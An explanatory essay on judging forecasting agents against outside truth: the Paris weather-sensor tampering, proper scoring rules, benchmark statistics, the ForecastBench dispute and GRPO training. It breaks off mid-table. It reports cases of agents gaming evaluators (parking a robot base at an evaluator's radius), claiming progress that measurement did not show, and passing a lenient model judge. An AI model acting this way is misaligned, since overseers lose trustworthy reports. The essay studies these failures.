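# Scoring Learning Agents Against a Fixed Outside Truth, and What Happens When the Truth Is Costly, Late or Disputed

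## What it means to judge an agent by an outside truth

In machine learning, an agent is a program that answers questions or takes actions on somebody's behalf. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. To improve an agent, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They can ask people, another model or the agent itself. They can also use a truth oracle, a process outside all of these that determines what is true and gives each answer a numerical score by a rule fixed in advance. The truth might come from the weather, a proof checker or a suite of software tests.

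Without an outside truth to check against, an agent can seem to improve when it has not. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress*, set an agent to work on an open-ended task and measured its results on simulated users whom it could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. This was a small pilot with artificial users, so the percentage may not carry over to other settings. But when an agent reports improvement every time, its reports cannot distinguish the cycles that improved from those that did not, whatever the true rate of progress.

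### Event, record, verdict and score

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 that tomorrow's highest temperature at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport will be 19 °C. To score that answer, we need to distinguish four things.

The event is what happens in the air at the airport, and the record is what the instrument logs. The two can differ even when nobody is at fault. A thermometer in the open absorbs radiation from the sun and the ground, so its temperature can differ from that of the air around it. ISO (2007) warns that errors of up to 5 K (five degrees Celsius) may occur even behind the usual protective screen.

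The verdict is the answer to the written question, given the record. Polymarket, a prediction market on which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, runs questions of this sort. Struct, a site that tracks such markets, reproduces the rules for 6 April 2026. They base the verdict on one station's figures, as shown on one website in whole degrees, and exclude any revision that appears after the data are final. The wording of a question matters because one about whether the day's high is 19 °C settles as No if the high is 20 °C, even though in ordinary speech the temperature has "reached" 19 °C.

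The last step is to score the forecast, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent's forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the verdict is Yes and 0.49 if it is No.

In April 2026, a Paris weather sensor's readings seem to have differed from the actual temperature. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, that the Charles de Gaulle sensor jumped to 22 °C at about seven in the evening on 6 April, after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C. A Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22 °C. Nine days later the sensor reached 22 °C again. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader staked $119 on the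 second spike and made $21,398 in profit, and an analytics firm found no other station in the area that had recorded the spike. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering. When these reports appeared, investigators had not established the cause, but a popular theory was that someone had heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer.

Now take an agent that gave 18 °C a probability of 0.8 for 6 April. If the spike was artificial and the true high was 18 °C, the agent's forecast was good. But the record was 22 °C, so the verdict on 18 °C is No and the agent gets a worse Brier score, 0.64 instead of 0.04. In that case, the error would be in the record, since the rules and the arithmetic worked as intended.

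### Resolvers, scoring rules and verifiers

A truth oracle has two parts, a resolver and a scoring rule. The resolver records what happened or which answer is right. In the Paris case, it consists of the station, the website and the market's written rules. The scoring rule takes a forecast and a recorded outcome and returns a number.

The parts should be kept separate, because securing one does not secure the other. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public benchmark of the same name for forecasting agents. Agents submit sealed probabilities on Polymarket questions. A blockchain program that nobody can alter afterwards computes the scores, using outcomes from a separate system that Polymarket also uses. Blockchain developers call this separate system the "oracle", so their term covers only the resolver. The arithmetic is about as safe from interference as it can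 be, but a false reading at an airport would still pass through it like any other reading.

A resolver can itself be a language model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train one model to forecast news events and use another to determine what happened. The second model can act as a resolver because it reads articles from after the forecast date, which the forecaster cannot see. It never sees the forecasts, and training does not change it. Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise without giving the forecaster any influence over its own reward. They seem right about influence, but mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying than noise because a forecaster could learn the pattern.

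When a program can check an answer immediately, the resolver is a verifier. Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers are the standard examples. The table compares two kinds of verifier with two oracles that depend on the physical world.

| Truth oracle | What the designer cares about | Record | Question for the verdict | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world event | The day's highest air temperature | The station's logged maximum | Was the logged maximum 19 °C? | Hours to years |
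| Proof checker | Whether a theorem holds | The result of checking each formal step | Did every step pass? | Seconds to minutes |
| Unit tests | Whether a program does what its users need | The program's output on chosen inputs | Did every output match the expected one? | Seconds to minutes |
| Laboratory measurement | How strongly a compound binds to a protein | The instrument's signal | Was the signal above a threshold set beforehand? | Days to months |

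The proof checker leaves the smallest gap between truth and record, because a proof is a formal object and the checker inspects all of it. But somebody has to translate the theorem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof establishes a different theorem. Unit tests leave a wider gap because they check a program's behaviour only on inputs that their author thought of.

The word "oracle" has an older and nearly opposite use in AI safety. An oracle AI can do nothing except answer questions, so it produces the kind of answers that a truth oracle marks. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study how to keep such a system from manipulating the people who read its answers. One of their designs also includes a truth oracle, in the form of an automatic system that scores the AI. On randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the AI's answer, and the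 automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the AI according to how close its answer was.

Software engineers use the word "oracle" in a closer sense. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 and later described it as an "external mechanism" for checking a program's output (quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares every practical test oracle with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. A practical oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general it cannot be both, so designers should expect some false positives (wrong answers that the oracle accepts) or false negatives (right answers that it rejects).

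Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applies the idea to agent benchmarks and points out that a benchmark's scoring always returns a verdict, whether or not that verdict is valid. In one case, an airline agent cancels a reservation against the airline's policy. The agent fails when the final database is compared with the correct one, but passes when a language model evaluates the transcript, which is polite throughout.

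### Selection and training

Developers use scores to select agents and to train them. Selection means keeping the agents that score best. For example, a company might run ten forecasting agents on the same 500 questions and deploy the best one, without changing any of them. Training means changing an agent's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to raise its score.

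Selection and training often mix in practice. Turtel and colleagues describe an earlier project, by Halawi and colleagues, in which a model wrote several reasoned forecasts for each question. The researchers used the outcomes to select the best forecasts, then trained the model to imitate them. Agents can also improve without changes to their parameters. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's parameters from its scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory and tools around the model. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one is selecting, even if the agent appears to have learned something.

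Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on a score. The agent tries something and receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely, without needing examples of good reasoning. Say the agent makes four attempts at the Paris question and answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the verdict is Yes. The first two attempts have better Brier scores than the average of the four, so the algorithm strengthens the reasoning that led to them and weakens the rest. On a single day this can reward luck, since 0.5 may have been the sensible forecast. It takes many days for the reward to favour reasoning that yields accurate probabilities. When the reward comes from a verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

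Reward can also be learned or self-generated. A learned reward is a score from a model trained on human judgements or prompted to imitate them. A self-generated reward comes from the agent's own outputs, for instance from how well its answers agree with one another or how confident it is in them.

Selection and training both search for high scores, and they will find some that the designer never had in mind. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics* (2026), for example, an agent proposed robot skills over 123 rounds, and a set of evaluators accepted or rejected them. For much of the run, an evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a fixed radius of the arm's base. The agent's approach skill learned to park the base at exactly that radius, where the arm could not reach the object. Hundreds of recorded successes fall within a millimetre of that radius.

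Correct scores do not entirely remove the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that uses a weather station's report to answer questions about the weather. One day the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. An honest agent, which has learned to report its best guess about the wind, will discount the gauge. An agent that has learned to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true may repeat the reading, if the evaluators rely on the same gauge. While the gauge worked, the two agents gave the same answers and earned the same scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

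### The conditions the method relies on

A score from a truth oracle is informative only under certain conditions, and it is better to know them before looking at any results.

The truth must be exogenous, which means that neither the agent nor its answers influence it. In a toy model by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company is heading for a profit of 6. The AI forecasts 6, but investors react to the published forecast and the profit comes out at 7.8. A trader who warms a thermometer breaks the same condition more crudely, by changing the recorded temperature but not the weather.

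The oracle must also be immutable, meaning that nobody changes it while agents are being compared or trained. *GroundEval* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents by fixed rules, explains that if the same behaviour always receives the same score, a change in score between two versions of an agent must come from the agent. The Paris market, however, changed weather stations. On 16 April the question about 19 °C, in Struct's copy, was still settled by readings from the Charles de Gaulle station. Five days later, as Polyguana's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 19°C on April 21* (2026) shows, it was settled by readings from Paris-Le Bourget. An agent whose score improved between those dates may have become better at forecasting, or the new station may have been easier to predict. Changes can be harder to spot. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark for tool-using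 agents in which the scoring program computes the expected result from data that can change.

Fidelity is how closely the resolver's record matches the truth the designer cares about. It can conflict with immutability. Polymarket's rule against later revisions keeps a verdict from changing, which anyone comparing forecasters should want. But under that rule, if the French weather service struck the 22 °C reading from its records after the data were final, the verdict would still rest on 22 °C.

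Finally, the truth has to be affordable to find out, available in time and agreed on. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking an AI whether a medical treatment will work yields useful answers only if somebody sometimes tests the treatment, and a clinical trial may cost far more than the answer is worth to the people training the AI. A forecast of the climate in 2050 can't be scored against the outcome until 2050. Forecasters predicting "the temperature in Paris" need to agree beforehand on which thermometer counts, because the readings at Charles de Gaulle and Le Bourget can differ by a degree.

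## How a scoring rule turns outcomes into a ranking

Even if the forecasters agree on a thermometer and its readings are accurate, someone still has to choose the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some natural formulas reward an agent for reporting probabilities it does not believe.

One of these is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If it reports 0.7, it is off by 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one, for an average of 0.42. If it reports 1, it is exactly right 70% of the time and off by 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.30. So the agent does better by claiming a certainty it doesn't have. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, show that the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the agent's belief is exactly one half.

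A scoring rule is strictly proper when reporting one's true probability gives a better expected score than any other report.

### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

Let q be the true probability of the event and p the agent's report. With probability q the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

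q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent controls only p, and p appears only in the term (p − q)². That term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the honest report, p = q, is the single best one.

When q is 0.7, the term q(1 − q) is 0.21. This is the average penalty for an honest report, and even a perfectly informed forecaster can't avoid it. A report of 0.9 adds 0.2², or 0.04, which raises the average penalty to 0.25. A report of 0.5 is equally far from 0.7, so its average penalty is also 0.25.

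If q is the agent's own belief, the algebra shows that the agent has no reason to misreport it. If q is the real chance of the event, the same algebra shows that agents with more accurate probabilities get better scores on average, so an honest agent still scores badly if its belief is inaccurate.

### Other proper rules

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting credits to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and again lower is better. When q is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.61 on average and a report of 0.9 scores 0.76.

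The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. If an agent gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that does not happen, its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.999, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. A wrong forecast of 1 has an infinite logarithmic score, so one such answer puts an agent at the bottom of the ranking whatever else it got right.

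Both rules come from a single construction, which the mathematician Leonard Savage described in 1971 and which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains with a picture. The construction starts with a strictly convex curve G, one that bends upwards everywhere, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the agent reports p, the straight line that touches the curve at p determines its reward. The reward is the line's height at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If G′ is the slope of the curve, these two rewards are G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and G(p) − pG′(p).

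The agent's expected reward is the average of the two rewards with weights q and 1 − q, which is the height of the line at q. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch. So the most the agent can expect is the height of the curve at q, and it gets that only from the tangent at q, which means reporting q. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), with a minus sign because we are now counting rewards instead of penalties. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21, and the tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 there, which matches the two penalties found earlier. For the logarithmic score, G(p) is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

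Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove the converse, that under a mild technical condition every strictly proper rule comes from some strictly convex function. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theorem to McCarthy, who in 1956 gave a version for questions with finitely many answers.

There are infinitely many such curves, and so infinitely many strictly proper rules, which can rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher, because 0.51 is 0.19 from the true probability and 0.9 is 0.2 from it. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, gives the first forecaster the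 higher expected score, 0.73 to 0.71. Under any of these rules, an agent does best by reporting the probability it believes, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, preferably before seeing any results.

### Splitting a score into its causes

An average score doesn't reveal why an agent did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability, so that all the 80% forecasts sit together. Then

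Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all questions that came out Yes, so it depends only on the questions. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability the agent stated in each group and the frequency of Yes outcomes in that group. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. It measures how well the agent separates likely events from unlikely ones, and is unrelated to the term "resolver".

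For example, an agent might forecast the chance of rain on each of 100 days. On 50 of them it reports 0.8, and rain falls on 35. On the other 50 it reports 0.2, and rain falls on 15. Rain falls on half of all the days, so uncertainty is 0.25. In each group, the forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Each group's frequency differs from the overall frequency of one half by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

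This agent is overconfident. Its developer could fix that by replacing every 0.8 with 0.7 and every 0.2 with 0.3, which would bring the score to 0.21. Improving the resolution is harder, because the agent would need to know more about the weather. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, one artificial agent beat the market price through better resolution (0.065 against 0.058) despite worse reliability, and another beat it almost entirely through better reliability.

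The uncertainty term also explains why raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. An agent that always forecasts the overall share of events that happen scores 0.25 if that share is half and 0.09 if it is one in ten, though its skill is the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point by noting that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is not impressive. Gneiting and Raftery conclude that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations.

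A common remedy is to compare each agent with a reference forecast on the same questions. Subtracting the reference's score is safe, because the agent's report doesn't affect it. Meteorologists often use a "skill score" instead, which divides the agent's improvement over the reference by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper.

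Suppose an agent forecasts a single question, and its Brier score is divided by that of a reference forecast of 0.2. The reference scores 0.64 after a Yes and 0.04 after a No, so an error after a No counts sixteen times as much as the same error after a Yes. An agent that believes the chance is 0.5 then gets its best expected score by reporting about 0.06. Murphy showed that this incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

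### How many questions it takes to see past luck

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an agent that reports the true probability, but a ranking comes from a finite set of outcomes, so a worse forecaster can finish ahead by chance. Suppose two agents forecast a series of independent events that each have a true probability of 0.7. One always reports 0.7 and the other always reports 0.9. The second agent is the worse forecaster, but it scores better whenever an event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over ten events, it finishes ahead about 15% of the time and ties about 23% of the time. Over 100 events, it finishes ahead only about 1% of the time.

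Real contests are usually closer than the one between those two agents. Foresight Arena, a blockchain benchmark, is useful because its designers, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, worked out in advance how many questions it needs.

Before a deadline, each agent publishes a hash, which is a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. The secret number keeps rivals from guessing the forecasts. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and the blockchain program recomputes the hash and accepts the forecasts if it matches. An agent therefore can't copy a rival or revise a forecast after reading the news. The benchmark also stores Polymarket's price for each question at the deadline and treats it as a forecast. The program subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's to get what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the Alpha Score, so an agent that repeats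 the market price gets zero. If the market price is 0.6, the agent reports 0.8 and the event happens, the difference on that question is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in the agent's favor.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove that the variance of an agent's edge on one question is 4q(1 − q)(m − p)², where q is the true probability, m is the market price and p is the agent's forecast. They assume near-even questions and an agent that typically differs from the market by 0.15. The standard deviation from luck on one question is then 0.15, more than seven times a true average edge of 0.02, so it would take many questions to reveal that edge.

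Averaging over n questions divides the luck in a score by the square root of n. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov want a test that wrongly credits an unskilled agent 5% of the time and detects a skilled one 80% of the time (its "power"). This requires an edge about 2.49 times the luck that remains after averaging. With an edge of 0.02 and luck of 0.15 per question, solving 0.02 = 2.49 × 0.15/√n gives about 350 questions, or 50 rounds of seven.

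An edge of 0.01 would take about 1,400 questions on the same assumptions. That fourfold increase is a little misleading because it keeps the agent's disagreement with the market at 0.15 while the edge shrinks, which describes an agent that is often wrong when it disagrees. An agent that was exactly right and differed from the market by only 0.1 would also have an edge of 0.01, but would need about 620 questions by the same formula. But all these figures assume that the questions are independent, and seven questions about one election carry less information than seven about different subjects.

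Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have so far published only simulated results. Three of their artificial agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after 50 rounds, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The random guesser was easy to spot because it scored 0.139 worse than the market. A benchmark of this size is too small to rank good forecasters, though it can quickly identify bad ones.

### The best of many agents

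The figure of 350 questions applies to a single agent chosen before the results come in. Developers usually test many agents and report the best.

Suppose 100 agents are all exactly as good as the market, and their luck is independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent will appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. In Foresight Arena's setting, the standard error after 350 questions is 0.15/√350, or about 0.008. The top agent will therefore appear to beat the market by about 0.02 through luck alone, which is the same edge the 350 questions were supposed to detect.

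Agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 of them may behave more like ten or twenty independent ones, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A tamper-proof record doesn't help much either, because anybody with an Ethereum address can enter Foresight Arena, and one developer can hold many addresses. A developer could enter 100 agents and advertise the one that came first, and every number on the blockchain would still be correct.

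The best fix is to test the winner again on fresh questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, did something like this in its spring 2026 tournament when it chose the ten best bots on one set of questions and compared them with professional forecasters on another. When fresh questions are too expensive, statisticians can require stronger evidence for each agent in proportion to the number of agents they examined.

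### Prizes for first place

Ranking forecasters also changes what they have an incentive to report. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters, one who believes its probability is 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. A proper scoring rule scores their reports, and the forecaster with the better score wins the prize.

If both forecasters report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, but her payment depends on winning, not on that score.

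This happens in practice. In 2017 Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a competition to predict college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The same problem can arise with AI agents through the way developers tune and select them. A developer who wants the top place may tune an agent to exaggerate. Even without that intention, a developer who runs many agents on a handful of questions and keeps the best scorer will tend to keep a bold one. In the earlier example, the agent that reported 0.9 beat the agent that reported 0.7 on most single events.

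Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a contest's winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. The contest has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

Their remedy is to award the prize by lottery. Each forecaster is scored with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organiser adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average score of the others. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster's chance of winning, by her own estimate,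 is 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

Those percentages also show that the lottery is hardly better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest a second version for many events, which runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches certainty. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they treat the events as unrelated. Neither version works with the logarithmic score, because its unlimited penalties could require a negative probability of winning.

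A developer who owns all the agents can simply judge them by their scores and ignore who came first. The lottery is meant for contests where the organiser has one prize to give and the entrants want to win it.

### The ForecastBench dispute

A public argument in the summer of 2026 involved nearly all of these difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who finished near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series such as share prices. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported in *ForecastBench* that superforecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions in 2024. The p-value, the probability of a gap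 at least this large if the two were equally good, was below 0.001.

The leaderboard reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 0.5 scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index in March 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6 overall and the best AI systems scored 67.9. A straight-line projection had the best AI systems matching superforecasters in May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

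The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues say it is because it rises whenever the Brier score falls. As a reader pointed out in a comment, that doesn't follow. On a single question, the index is the absolute error reversed so that higher is better, so an agent that believes there is a 70% chance of rain maximizes its expected score by reporting 100%. This matters little in practice, because the average Brier score varies little over hundreds of questions, which leaves almost no incentive to exaggerate. Converting a given set of Brier scores to the index also leaves the ranking unchanged.

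#### The claim of parity

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to pass the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thinks those questions are in some ways the better test, since they often call for judgement about one-off events.

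A p-value of 0.41 means that the data can't distinguish Cassi from the superforecasters, which doesn't show that the two are equal. A real difference can go undetected in a small sample, and by August only 57 of the market questions that superforecasters had answered had resolved. On Foresight Arena's assumptions, 57 questions are enough to reliably detect an edge of about 0.05 over the market, but not a smaller one. The institute also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped and that the results suggested parity more than superiority.

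#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had been criticising the benchmark since the spring. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. It also warned readers against the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen back by April as more questions resolved. We should expect some early leaders in a large field to fall back like this. The company added that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons.

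Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responded to the July announcement. Its main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone. AI systems have improved since then, but the human scores have not been updated. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions, so comparing their scores depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

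I think this objection succeeds against any claim that AI has matched the best that human forecasters can do. It is weaker against the institute's actual claim, which was about the human scores on ForecastBench. The institute listed the age of those scores first among its caveats and acknowledged that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the scores from a second round like the first would also go out of date.

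Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were forecasting or merely repeating the market. ForecastBench shows many systems the market's price, and the institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. By contrast, Good Judgment noted, superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US central bank would cut interest rates in September 2025, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. But one such success is very weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 100% on an event that happens beats a forecast of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score.

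#### Testing 527 forecasters against the market

One measurable part of the copying question is whether anyone on the leaderboard does better than the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entries, using more than 420,000 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by 11 August. For each entry, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the forecaster's and estimated the uncertainty in the difference by repeatedly resampling the questions.

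With 527 tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by luck. Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

Two forecasters came close. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' score was 0.0173 lower (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that we may read these two results without the correction, because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis began.

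This is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for comparison in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out its system in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and the August test includes the questions that had put it there. Testing a system on the same data that led to its selection creates the selection bias described above, even if somebody else selected it. Cassi may well have a real edge, but its performance on questions that resolved after July would be better evidence.

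Dominus also found that the benchmark scores forecasters against a more accurate price than the one in their prompt. The prompt price is ten days older and has a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price used in scoring. When Dominus asked why, the institute answered that systems on the main leaderboard have tools, so the price on the day the forecast is due is the right reference. That seems reasonable for a system that can look up the current price. Submitting the older price would earn an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that.

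Models score much higher on market questions when they can see the market price. The institute runs baseline models with and without it, and their median index on these questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without. Always answering 0.5 scores 50. A high score on these questions can therefore come mostly from the market. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often arrive at a similar number. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

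The published index has a further problem, which the table shows. It combines figures from Good Judgment and Dominus for market questions.

| Market questions, 2026 | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' edge over the market (Brier score) | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Index for submitting the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

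The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts and their edge had not changed. The institute computes the index by adding each forecaster's adjusted score to the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. The AI row shows an improvement of less than one point, but measured against the market price, the best AI system went from half a point behind to more than four points ahead. The harder pool therefore made the superforecasters appear to decline and hid most of the progress in AI.

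#### Where the comparison stands

Metaculus offers a cleaner test, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Under the logarithmic score used here, a gap of 0.26 points on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between forecasting 70.2% and 70% for an event that then happens. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, roughly the difference between forecasting 70% and 57%.

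Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. But Wilson's result addresses Good Judgment's complaint about the frozen baseline, at least for the short-term questions that Metaculus asks. It also makes the institute's July claim more believable than the ForecastBench data alone could.

Forecasters have been changing their minds accordingly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew an earlier judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but described the recent tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered the matter settled for traditional questions and had moved on to conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election.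 The Forecasting Research Institute had tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

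## Training an agent on outcomes

The tournaments in the previous section only scored forecasters. A developer can also use such scores to train a language model to forecast better.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's parameters determine the probability of each possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Repeated attempts at the same question therefore contain different reasoning and end in different forecasts, and training uses those differences.

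The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at one question.
2. A scorer gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
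4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an attempt with a negative one becomes less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

An older method, PPO, needs a second neural network of about the same size to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which takes much less compute. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far a single batch of attempts can move a token's probability, and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself.

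DeepSeek trained a model on about 144,000 mathematics questions with known right answers, sampling 64 attempts at each. The model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. In forecasting, the right answer is a probability, but a forecast can be scored only against whether the event happened.

### One group of forecasts

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's four attempts end in forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of about −0.25. Subtracting that average gives the advantages in the second column.

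| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average at a true probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.39 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | +0.24 | −0.41 | +0.04 |

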